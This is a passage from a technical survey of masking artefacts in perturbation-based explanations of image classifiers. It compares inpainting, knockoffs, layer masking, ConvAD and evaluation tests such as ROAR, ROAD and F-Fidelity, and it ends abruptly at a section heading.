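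This is still a cut-off, so it treats all accepted inputs alike. But it selects among different ways to fill in the same hidden features, without using the model's output. It must also compute an average for every set of visible features, so it can't drop the sets that hide an important feature.

Keeping only typical inputs can give credit to features the model doesn't use. If two features usually occur together, fixing one also limits the values the other can take among those inputs. Taufiq and colleagues measured this with two features with a correlation of 0.85. The correct model used only feature 1. They then changed it to respond to feature 2 as well, but only outside a region containing about 99.9% of the data. Both versions had a test error of zero. The table shows how often each method ranked feature 2 first across 500 data points.

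| Method | Correct model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interventional Shapley | 0% | More than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

The ordinary method was perfect on the correct model but easy to mislead. ManifoldShap made a few errors but was much harder to mislead. Enlarging the region Z makes ManifoldShap more like the ordinary method, and so easier to mislead. Shrinking Z excludes more unusual inputs but makes the explanation depend more on which features occur together.

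ManifoldShap also resisted attempts to conceal racial bias in models for two crime datasets. The models used only race or the racial make-up of a community inside Z, and invented columns unrelated to the task outside it. ManifoldShap never ranked an invented column first, while the three other methods did so more often than they ranked race first. However, the researchers used the same region Z to build the deceptive models and to explain them, so ManifoldShap was given unusually accurate information about where the deception took place.

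None of these experiments used images, and a constant fill would prevent ManifoldShap from working as intended. When hidden regions are always filled with grey, each set of visible regions produces only one masked image. If the detector rejects that image, there is nothing left to average and v(S) is undefined. If the detector gives it a score s, the formula becomes s·f(x′)/s = f(x′), so the score cancels and any artefact remains. ManifoldShap can help only if the hidden regions can be filled in several ways, at least one of which looks natural beside the visible part.

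## Removing regions without creating the artefact

Filters and weights deal with a distorted output after the mask has caused it. Other methods try to prevent the distortion, either by replacing the hidden region with natural-looking content or by changing the network's computation to exclude the region.

### Filling the hole with plausible content

Inpainting fills a hole in an image with content that fits the surroundings. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use it to estimate u*, the ideal average over all plausible contents of the hidden region. The true distribution of those contents is unknown, so a trained inpainting network takes its place. Their method, FIDO, searches for a small region that preserves the prediction:

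1. Every cell of a 56×56 grid starts with a 0.5 probability of staying visible.
2. FIDO draws a batch of masks from these probabilities, and the inpainter fills the holes.
3. Each filled image gets a score that rises with the log-odds of the target class, ln p − ln(1 − p), and falls with the size of the visible region.
4. FIDO uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the probabilities and repeats the process for 300 batches. The final probabilities form the heat map.

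This takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor. Chang and colleagues tested the maps by cropping each photograph to the important region, enlarging the crop and classifying it. The score is lower, and therefore better, when the crop is small and the target-class probability is high. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FIDO scored −0.021 with its strongest inpainter, 0.766 with blur and 0.836 with the average colour. A crop contains no fill, so the test doesn't favour the inpainter's own output. However, the inpainted maps were worse at locating objects, with an error of 57.0% against 53.1% for the average colour. A box in the centre of every image had a lower error than either, at 46.9%. The researchers reply that a small set of decisive pixels needn't cover the whole object.

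Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, give more direct evidence that inpainting reduces masking artefacts. In one photograph, greying out the background around a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still there. Across 200 photographs, a ResNet-50 assigned about 20.5% of LIME's grey-filled images to three classes, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). With inpainted fills, its predictions were spread almost evenly across classes. A grey 53×53 patch placed outside the object changed the target-class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch.

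The explanations also improved, though not as much. The third row below is a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's search, which normally uses blur. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Deletion score | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.1996 → 0.1769 | 41.9% → 38.95% |
| LIME | 0.1355 → 0.1171 | 28.05% → 26.55% |
| Search for a region to delete | 0.1530 → 0.1311 | 24.4% → 24.03% |

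The deletion test replaced pixels with zeros, so the inpainted methods had no advantage from a matching fill. But the sliding patch still located objects no better than a box around the whole image, which has an error of about 39%.

The inpainter took 0.2 seconds for a 512×512 image. At that rate, LIME's 1,000 samples would take more than three minutes, and the sliding patch's 4,356 positions would take almost 15.

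### What inpainters do badly

An inpainter that removes a bird from a photograph only has to continue the background. Filling in everything except the bird is much harder. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this, the inpainter pasted feathers and beaks into the background.

FIDO keeps a small region and fills in the rest, so it depends on this harder task. Chang and colleagues chose this approach because searching for a small region to delete gave more artefacts. A deletion search succeeds if it raises the score of any of the other 999 classes, which gives it more ways to exploit the network's quirks. Agarwal and Nguyen preferred deletion, and their search had a lower localisation error than FIDO (24.03% against 27.9%). Their search reached 24.4% with blur instead of inpainting, so most of that advantage came from the search, not the inpainter.

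Newer inpainters produce more realistic images. Lindl and colleagues use a network called LaMa to fill in the regions LIME removes, and let the user enlarge the mask beyond the superpixel. The larger mask might help when a thin rim of the object would otherwise remain and cause the inpainter to redraw it. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes inpainted images as in-distribution, but this depends on the mask. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, and reports that it works poorly on scattered single pixels and fails to capture some fine-grained classes. The researchers filled at most half of each image, about as much as LIME and RISE typically hide, because the model often added another object when it had to fill more.

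Diffusion models can also change unmasked parts of the image. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) traces these changes to the step that compresses and reconstructs the whole image. Copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask removes them.

### Can a realistic fill restore the evidence?

Balasubramanian and Feizi object that if a mask hides a dog's snout, the most likely completion may be another snout. Hiding it would then barely change the classifier's output, and the snout would look unimportant. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) describes the same mechanism in image editing, where the visible part of an object can reveal what was hidden and lead the model to generate an object that should not appear. Inpainters also sometimes insert random objects, which add new evidence.

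One of FIDO's tests would not detect this problem. Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 images and treated a higher target-class probability as a sign of a better fill, so an inpainter that redraws the object would score very well.

The usual reply is that one should sample many completions rather than one, in proportion to their plausibility, and average the classifier's outputs. This average estimates the prediction given only the visible part. If the visible part shows a dog's ears, and nine out of ten dogs with similar ears have a visible snout, nine out of ten completions should contain one.

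Inpainting answers the out-of-distribution objection only if the explanation is about the information a region carries. Suppose a classifier uses only the snout, giving "dog" a confidence of 0.9 when there is one and 0.1 when there isn't. Suppose also that the inpainter draws a snout in 90% of its completions when the ears are visible, and in 20% when both the ears and the snout are hidden.

| Visible parts | Average over inpainted fills | Fill that never contains a snout |
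|---|---|---|
| Snout and ears | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Snout only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ears only | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.26 | 0.1 |

With inpainted fills, LIME would give the snout an importance of 0.36 and the ears 0.28, compared with 0.8 and 0 with the other fill. The ears get credit because they help predict the classifier's output on the complete picture, even though the classifier doesn't use them. A sliding patch avoids that error, but it gives the snout only 0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08. So averaging correctly estimates u*, but it may still mislead someone who wants to know which pixels the classifier uses.

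The average also needs enough samples. If half the fills give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1, the standard error of the mean is about 0.18 with five fills and 0.04 with 100. LIME can use one fill per mask because its regression averages over 1,000 masks. A search that keeps the masks with the highest probabilities needs more fills per mask, because with only one it would favour masks whose fill happened to give a high probability.

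### Getting the proportions right

Averaging does not correct for an inpainter that produces certain contents too often. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generator limits their method. They also found that one of their inpainters worked better when it returned its mean prediction than when it drew samples. The classifier's output for an average picture generally differs from its average output over the possible pictures, so using the mean prediction departs from the formula for u*.

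*GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) generates varied fills for Anchors, a method that looks for regions that preserve the prediction however the rest of the image changes. Its generator turns a random list of numbers into an image. GANchors adjusts the list until the generated image closely matches the visible regions, then uses the rest of that image as the fill. Different starting lists give different fills, but nothing ensures that each kind of fill appears as often as it should. Explaining the classification of a handwritten digit took 0.08 minutes with the original method, which pastes in parts of other images, and 34.87 minutes with generated fills. A network that suggests good starting lists cut the time with generated fills to 1.62 minutes.

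*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) seeks variety by prompting a model to describe possible contents of the hidden region, using only the visible part as evidence. The model then turns each description into a caption of 35 to 55 words for the image generator FLUX. This should produce distinct alternatives, but it doesn't show how likely each one is.

A practical check is to repeat the analysis with an unrelated inpainter. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this in a study of which objects matter to descriptions of a scene, regenerating all 1,306 edited scenes with a different type of model and retesting 19 vision-language models. The gap it had found between people and models remained. When results agree like this, one inpainter's tendencies are less likely to have caused them, though two inpainters can share a tendency, such as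 giving dogs snouts.

### Knockoffs

Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, try to keep the fill realistic while making it as unlike the hidden content as possible. A knockoff is an artificial copy X̃ of the features X with two properties:

- Exchangeability: swapping any fixed set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of X and X̃ unchanged.
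- No extra information: once X is known, X̃ says nothing more about the label Y. This holds if the procedure never looks at the label.

The first property means that a picture with some pixels swapped still follows the training distribution. This is guaranteed only if the pixels are chosen in advance, so it may not hold when a search picks them by their effect on the classifier.

Exchangeability also limits how much a knockoff can differ from the original. Suppose two pixels always have the same value. After the first pixel is swapped with its knockoff, the knockoff must still match the second pixel, so it has to equal the original. The better the visible part determines the hidden part, the more of the hidden part a knockoff must restore, whichever algorithm generates it.

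Popescu and colleagues build an approximate knockoff one pixel at a time. They set a pixel to zero, pass the image through a network that compresses and reconstructs it, and keep the reconstructed value of that pixel before moving to the next. A 28×28 digit takes 784 passes, and a 224×224 photograph would take 50,176. They make one knockoff image and reuse it for every mask, which saves time but gives only one sample.

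The knockoff experiments covered only handwritten digits. On the cropping test used for FIDO, at one of three thresholds for the map, searches for a sufficient region scored −0.391 with knockoffs, −0.334 with ordinary generated fills and −0.228 with pixels set to the background value. Knockoffs did better mainly on the digits 0, 3 and 8, while ordinary generated fills were usually better on the others. The knockoffs sometimes failed because they looked like a typical example of the same digit. This is compatible with the second property, which rules out only information that X doesn't already contain, so a knockoff of a 3 can itself be a 3.

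### Fills designed to change the output

In *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025) use a classifier that decides whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated. They look for nearly invisible noise that makes the classifier label a manipulated picture as real, then fill the removed regions with patches from the picture with this noise added.

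The search needs only the classifier's outputs. It adds small random noise u to the picture and subtracts the same noise, and estimates the direction that makes "real" more probable:

g = (1 / 2nσ) Σⱼ [ f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ) ] uⱼ

Here f is the probability of "real", n is 40 and σ is 0.001. The algorithm shifts each pixel value slightly in the direction of g and repeats this until the classification changes or 80 rounds have passed. LIME, SHAP, RISE and SOBOL then replace regions with the corresponding parts of the altered picture.

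To test the explanations, Tsigos and colleagues attacked only the highest-ranked regions and measured how often the detector still recognised the fake. Lower accuracy suggests a better ranking. With the new fills, accuracy after attacks on LIME's top-ranked regions was 10.5 percentage points lower on average. RISE improved on two types of fake but got worse on the other two. On one of those two, accuracy after an attack on the top three regions rose from 62.2% to 78.4%. The new fills also increased LIME's time per image from 4.4 to 20.8 seconds.

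The researchers argue that the method avoids the out-of-distribution problem because the altered pictures look like the originals. But looking similar to a person is not enough, as Dabkowski and Gal's nearly invisible mask over a tabby cat showed. The method searches for noise patterns that disturb the classifier and leaves the manipulated face in place. The resulting map shows where this noise has the most effect, which may not be where the evidence of manipulation lies.

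The evaluation has the same weakness. The researchers point out that the test attack is separate from the one that produces the fill, since the test attack alters only selected regions. But both attacks use the same technique, so a map of the regions most vulnerable to that technique should score well even if it is a poor guide to the evidence.

### Layer masking

Token dropping lets a vision transformer process an image without the hidden patches. Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking to give convolutional networks something similar. The network carries a mask through its layers alongside the image. At a layer whose filters cover k×k cells, the method works as follows:

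1. It sets all hidden cells to zero.
2. It fills the hidden cells next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeats this k times to build a smooth margin.
3. It applies the layer as usual.
4. It marks an output cell as visible if its window contained at least one visible cell.

Before the final classification, this kind of network averages each feature over the grid. Layer masking divides that average by the fraction of the grid that is visible. For example, if a quarter of the grid is visible with a mean of 2 and the rest is zero, the plain average is 0.5, and dividing by 0.25 restores it to 2.

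The smooth margin affects accuracy more than you might expect. The figures below are ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over several ways of dividing the image and several orders of removing the regions.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.388 |
| Grey fill | 0.440 |
| Layer masking with zeros in place of the margin | 0.450 |
| Layer masking in the first two residual blocks only | 0.510 |
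| Layer masking throughout | 0.560 |

Without the margin, the method is hardly better than a grey fill, which supports the idea that abrupt edges cause much of the damage.

Layer masking also improved LIME. Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest in each of 512 images. Accuracy fell to 60.9% when LIME had used grey fills and to 33.4% when it had used layer masking. Since the test also used grey fills, any advantage from a matching fill should have gone to the grey version of LIME.

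Networks trained on images with grey patches are an exception. EfficientNet's average accuracy on images with randomly removed patches was 0.661 when the patches were filled with grey and 0.561 with layer masking.

### ConvAD

Chanchal and colleagues designed ConvAD on similar principles. After each convolution, it computes the share Φ of each filter window that was visible, by averaging the mask over the same window. It then compares the share with a threshold τ:

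M′ = 1 if Φ > τ, otherwise 0

Before the next convolution, the method multiplies the layer's outputs by M′, which sets those marked 0 to zero. It also does this before and after operations that change the size of the grid, such as pooling.

A row of seven cells with a filter three cells wide shows what the threshold does. The middle three cells are hidden.

| | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mask | 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 |
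| Visible shares after one layer | 2/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| New mask | 1 1 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 1 |
| Mask after two layers | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 |

With τ = 0 the hidden area disappears from the mask, and with τ = 0.5 the visible area disappears. Chanchal and colleagues used τ = 0, the same rule as in layer masking, in all their experiments.

The drawback is leakage at the border. A window that covers both visible and hidden cells produces one number, and no later step can separate the two contributions. The printed algorithm passes the original image to the first convolution, so hidden pixels near the border can influence outputs that τ = 0 keeps. Setting those pixels to zero beforehand would stop this but create an edge. The researchers also mention windows that include the padding around the image, and scattered masks, where nearly every window contains both visible and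 hidden cells. LIME's random superpixels can produce many such mixed windows.

### What the proof covers

Chanchal and colleagues prove that ConvAD doesn't change a network's output when nothing is hidden. The mask then contains only ones, so the average over a window of K cells is K · (1/K) = 1. This exceeds τ, so every output is multiplied by 1, and the same argument applies at the next checkpoint.

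The proof assumes that every window lies inside the image. At a corner, a 3×3 window may contain four real cells and five cells of padding. If the padding counts as hidden, the visible share is 4/9, and a threshold of τ = 0.5 would switch off that corner even in an unmasked image. The result still holds when τ = 0.

The theorem doesn't cover masked images, though, and an ordinary black fill also leaves the output unchanged when it covers no pixels. Whether ConvAD avoids artefacts depends on how the later layers process the zeros.

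An area where every feature is zero is probably much rarer inside these networks than individual zeros, which ReLU produces from every negative value, since even a plain wall usually activates something. The border of such an area is also abrupt, and the version of layer masking without a smooth margin, the closest published relative of ConvAD at τ = 0, produced a bright line of activity along that border. ConvAD's description also lacks a correction for the final average. If large parts of the last grid are zero, the averaged features shrink and the logits move closer together, much as they would at a higher temperature.

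So switching off activations doesn't guarantee that later layers receive familiar inputs. In most cases, ConvAD's explanations survived transplanting better than those from ordinary fills, which suggests the method helps. But the experiments measured the robustness, size and confidence of explanations, not whether the activations resembled those from whole photographs. Someone with access to the network could check the resemblance by applying a feature-based detector, such as the Mahalanobis score, at several layers.

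### Access, cost and the model explained

| Method | Access to the classifier | Main cost | Model that the explanation describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated fills | Outputs (FIDO also needs gradients) | One run of the generator per fill | The original, combined with the generator's assumptions |
| Knockoffs | Outputs, plus gradients for the published search | One pass per pixel to build each knockoff | The original, combined with the knockoff model |
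| Adversarial fills | Outputs | About 1,900 extra classifier runs per image | The original, near patterns that mislead it |
| Layer masking | Every layer | Padding before each convolution | The original weights with a changed computation |
| ConvAD | Every layer | A small extra convolution per layer | The original weights with a changed computation |
| Token dropping | The transformer's tokens | None, since fewer tokens need processing | The original weights with a shorter input |
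| Retraining with masks | Training data and weights | A full training run | A different network |

For a convolutional network whose code and weights are available, layer masking is a sensible first choice, unless the network was trained on grey patches. It doesn't rely on a generator's assumptions or require retraining. Someone who can only submit images and read the outputs can't use layer masking, but can still use generated fills. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses them in a method called TRIM to find backdoor triggers, which are patterns that an attacker has trained a classifier to respond to. TRIM inpaints one region at a time with Stable Diffusion and checks whether the prediction changes. The fill should be less likely to restore the removed evidence here, because the surroundings rarely reveal what an attacker's pattern looked like. For low-resolution images, TRIM uses a fill that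 takes less compute.

A filter is still useful when the classifier is closed and no good generator exists for the images, or when running a generator thousands of times would take too much compute. It can at least flag explanations that rest on very unusual images.

Filters can also improve generated fills. If an inpainter puts a beak in the sky, the explanation method can reject that fill and draw another for the same mask. As with ManifoldShap, every mask then stays in the sample, and the detector that flags bad fills should not use the classifier's output.

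*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) combines generated references with a detector that ranks how typical an input is compared with a set of held-out examples. If the examples and the new input come from the same distribution, and the scoring rule was fitted on other data, the cut-off limits the rate of false alarms, so a 5% cut-off would reject at most about one in 20 typical inputs. It doesn't limit how many bad fills the detector accepts.

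## How to test whether a filter improved an explanation

A filter is worth using only if the resulting explanation describes the classifier better. Researchers usually check explanations with the deletion and insertion tests of Petsiuk and colleagues. These tests also mask the image, so their scores contain the kind of artefacts the filter is meant to remove. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses zeros as the fill for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies both tests to vision-language models.

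### How a random ranking can get a perfect score

Suppose a photograph has four equal regions, one of which contains a dog. Two invented classifiers both give "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the whole image. The first responds only to the dog, so its output stays at 0.9 until the dog disappears and then falls to 0.1. The second falls to 0.1 as soon as any region turns black. These are the areas under their deletion curves, where lower is better:

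| Order of removal | Responds only to the dog | Collapses under any mask |
|---|---|---|
| Dog first | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random (average) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Dog last | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With the second classifier, perfect, random and worst possible rankings all get the same score, so the score wouldn't change even if a filter corrected the explanation completely.

Jain and colleagues' top-k test could not separate good explanations of ResNet-50 from random ones, and Balasubramanian and Feizi found that blacking out squares at random impaired a network more than blacking out the most salient squares first. A filter might therefore improve the deletion score merely by scattering the highly ranked regions.

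The result also depends on the fill. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet50 using 11 fills, and the ranking under the deletion test changed with the fill. They prove this can happen even with a linear model, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b. Setting feature i to zero removes wᵢxᵢ, which favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input. Adding random noise to it changes the output by an amount that depends only on wᵢ, which favours the gradient alone.

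Insertion rankings were more stable, but worryingly, this was because insertion scores came mostly from out-of-distribution images. At every step, Picard and colleagues measured how far the network's features were from those of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images they classed as out-of-distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from more typical ones. Insertion starts with only fill, so explanations score well if they quickly make the image resemble the training images again. For most fills, the network confidently predicted some class even when the fill had replaced the whole photograph, so a confidence filter would keep many of the out-of-distribution images.

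### Retraining, and the model it tests

One remedy is ROAR, the retraining approach that Jain and colleagues followed. In Hooker, Erhan and colleagues' *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), it works as follows:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new ResNet-50s from scratch on each altered training set.
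4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test set. A larger fall means a better explanation.

The argument for retraining is based on a result similar to the one Carter and colleagues found with random pixels. Removing a random 90% of the pixels reduced the original network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.53%.

Several common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking under ROAR. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

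However, ROAR tests new networks instead of the one being explained, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. For the wolf classifier that relied on snow, a correct explanation highlights the snow, so ROAR removes it from the training and test images. The new network can then learn to recognise the animals, and its accuracy may barely fall. The correct explanation would then get a poor score because the dataset contains other evidence, which the original classifier never used. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same objection, that ROAR reveals more about the dataset's key features than about a particular model.

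The problem also affects an experiment meant to validate ROAR. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four carried information about the label:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0

The list a is zero after its fourth entry, so only the first four features are informative. η is a disturbance shared by all 16 features, and ε is noise. They removed the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to be removed. They concluded that the test without retraining was wrong.

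But a linear model fitted to all 16 features will generally use the other 12 to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the first four, so removing those 12 deprives the original model of information it uses. The true ranking in this experiment describes the data and differs somewhat from the fitted model's ranking.

### Class information in the shape of the mask

A retrained network can also learn from the masks themselves, as may have happened with Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets. For example, suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation highlights the object and the test removes it, but the network can still infer the label from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the explanation gets a bad score.

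In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 on the black-and-white masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their analysis uses mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the masked image,

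I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask would add to the masked image. If the fill is one fixed colour, the masked image already reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and all the information in the mask contributes to the left side.

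Noisy linear imputation makes the removed region harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 4/6 × 0.6 + 4/12 × 0.3 = 0.5. When missing pixels are next to each other, the method solves their equations together. Finally, it adds a little noise.

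The test with this fill and no retraining is called ROAD (RemOve And Debias). The researchers ranked eight explanation methods under different versions of the test and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
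| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining the network hardly changed the rankings of explanation methods once the fill for removed pixels was less conspicuous. ROAD evaluates the original network and took 33 seconds per explanation method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR, which retrains the network.

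Tests that agree could still be wrong, though, because they could share an error. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) describes one shared by ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a finished heat map cannot add information about the classifier, but the blurred maps scored better than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

Blurring gathers the highly ranked pixels into blocks, and removing a block destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. Retrained networks were 71% accurate on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed, but only 28% accurate with a random rectangle of the same area removed, even though neither choice of pixels used any knowledge of the classifier.

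If a filter or weight smooths the maps of LIME or RISE, the maps' ROAR and ROAD scores could improve because of the smoothing alone. A fair comparison would therefore include a blurred copy of the unfiltered map.

### Fine-tuning one network on random masks

Training on random masks avoids the leak because the masks don't depend on the class or the explanation. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on images with up to a fraction β of their pixels missing. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked pixels, up to the same limit. For example, if an image has 1,000 pixels and β is 0.1, the test removes at most 100 pixels, so if an explanation highlights 400, the test removes a random quarter of them.

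Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the tests rank explanations correctly. They took explanations from two established methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM (which makes coarse heat maps from a network's deeper layers), and replaced growing shares of each with noise. More noise should make an explanation worse, so the correct ranking is known. In the table, −1 means that a test that removes important pixels gave exactly this ranking, and +1 means that it gave the reverse. R-Fidelity uses random partial removal without fine-tuning.

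| Images and explanation | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In one case, ordinary removal and ROAR both tended to rate noisier explanations as better. Random partial removal alone corrected the ranking in three of the four cases, and fine-tuning made a clear difference only in the fourth. Noise also scatters the highlighted pixels, so some of the differences may come from the layout of the masks. The comparison is still a useful preliminary check, because a test that does not detect deliberate damage to an explanation cannot be relied on to detect the effect of a filter.

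Another version removes one patch at a time. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, fine-tune a network on photographs, half of which have one random patch set to zero. They then delete each patch of a test image in turn and compare the fall in the target class's logit with the importance the explanation assigned to that patch. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours. It raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9% on whole images, and from 41.9% to 54.0% on images without the patches that mattered most for accuracy.

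That second gain suggests that unfamiliarity caused part of the original loss, though the network may also have learned to use other evidence. The test covers only single missing patches, so it gives little information about the half-hidden images that LIME and RISE produce.

Training the network on masked images can change which explanation method scores higher. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, scored methods by the area between two curves, one for removing the least important pixels first and one for removing the most important first. On food photographs, a signed version of Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a reference image and the original, scored 11.6 with an ordinary network and 67.7 with one trained on masked images. SmoothGrad-Squared scored 31.2 and 31.3, so it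 went from far ahead to far behind.

Masking artefacts may have hidden how well Integrated Gradients worked on the ordinary network. But in the second case, both the explanations and the scores came from a different network, which may be easier to explain and was two percentage points less accurate.

Fine-tuning changes a network less than training from scratch, but the objection to ROAR still applies in a weaker form, because similar accuracy doesn't show that the fine-tuned network relies on the same regions as the original. Fine-tuning may also remove the artefacts that a confidence filter is supposed to catch. The filter should use the original network's outputs, and the fine-tuned copy should be used only to evaluate the finished explanation.

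Fine-tuning is also worth checking with an out-of-distribution test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) used one to confirm that text with masked words was in-distribution for the model after fine-tuning.

### How much of a score is artefact?

In an earlier paper, *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Brocki and Chung kept the original network and estimated the size of the error. They call the accumulated loss of accuracy from blurring the most important pixels F, and split it into two parts:

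F = F_information + F_artefact

Blurring the least important pixels gives a second accuracy loss, U. If removing information never raises accuracy, the part of U caused by the artefact can't be larger than U. The least important pixels contain little useful information, so U is a fairly tight upper limit on that part.

The two sets of pixels form different patterns, which may cause different artefacts. To allow for this, Brocki and Chung also applied masks made for other photographs, shifted by a random distance so that they no longer matched the objects. Any extra damage from these masks raises the limit. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 with 40% of the pixels blurred. Both losses are multiplied by 100, and the last column follows from the other two.

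| Ranking | Loss of accuracy, F | Artefact, at most | Share of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 12.6 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 11% |
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 6% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 16.8 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Random | 8.1 | 3.0 | 37% |

All four methods beat the random ranking by more than the estimated error. SmoothGrad's lead of 0.5 points over its squared version is within the error, so those two are tied. An improvement of 0.5 points after filtering would likewise be weak evidence that the filter helped.

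These limits are for a strong blur, which caused the smallest losses when the researchers masked unimportant pixels. They also depend on a mask causing the same artefact wherever it is in a picture. That is doubtful when the outline of a mask can look like an object, as with the sunglasses described earlier.

### Scenes with removable parts

With synthetic images, researchers can remove part of an object without filling the gap with substitute pixels. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50 species of cartoon-like birds for *FunnyBirds*, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove a bird's beak, their software renders the scene again without it, so the background appears where the beak was.

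The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so such birds are in-distribution for the networks. The label for each of these birds divides the probability equally among all species that have its remaining parts. If three species differ only in their beaks, a bird from one of them with its beak missing gets a target of 1/3 for each species.

This choice of label makes the images especially useful as references because, when all species are equally common, 1/3 is also the average over the plausible beaks, which is the ideal value u* from earlier sections. But in an ordinary photograph, an absent part and an unknown part mean different things. A dog with no snout would be very strange, while a dog whose snout is hidden should still be classified as if it had one.

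Hesse and colleagues removed each part in turn, ranked the parts by the change in the target class's logit, and compared this ranking with the explanation's. All 24 combinations of network and explanation method had difficulty ranking the parts correctly. LIME was about as good as Integrated Gradients at finding the important parts, but worse at showing how important each one was. Removing one part at a time misses effects that depend on combinations of parts, so the reference ranking is a simplification.

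The researchers also checked whether explanations highlighted planted features, which are parts known to identify the species. This is weaker evidence of what the network uses than removing the parts and observing its output, because several sets of parts may identify the same bird. A perfectly accurate network must use at least one of those sets, but you can't tell which from its accuracy.

Results from either approach may not hold for natural photographs, because the birds have simple shapes and the networks were trained on images very different from those in ImageNet.

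### Object boxes and human judgement

Comparing heat maps with boxes that people drew around objects avoids masking, but Zheng and colleagues point out that these boxes reflect how people understand an image, which may not be how the model reaches its decision. The wolf classifier, for example, relied on snow.

Weighting by an inlier score may pull a heat map towards the main object whatever the classifier does, and people may then prefer the new map even if it explains the classifier no better. Objects tend to lie near the centre, so even a map that always highlights the middle can do well. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) therefore argues for comparing explanations with the best trivial map of this kind rather than with a random map, which is too easy to beat.

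### A direct test of a confidence filter

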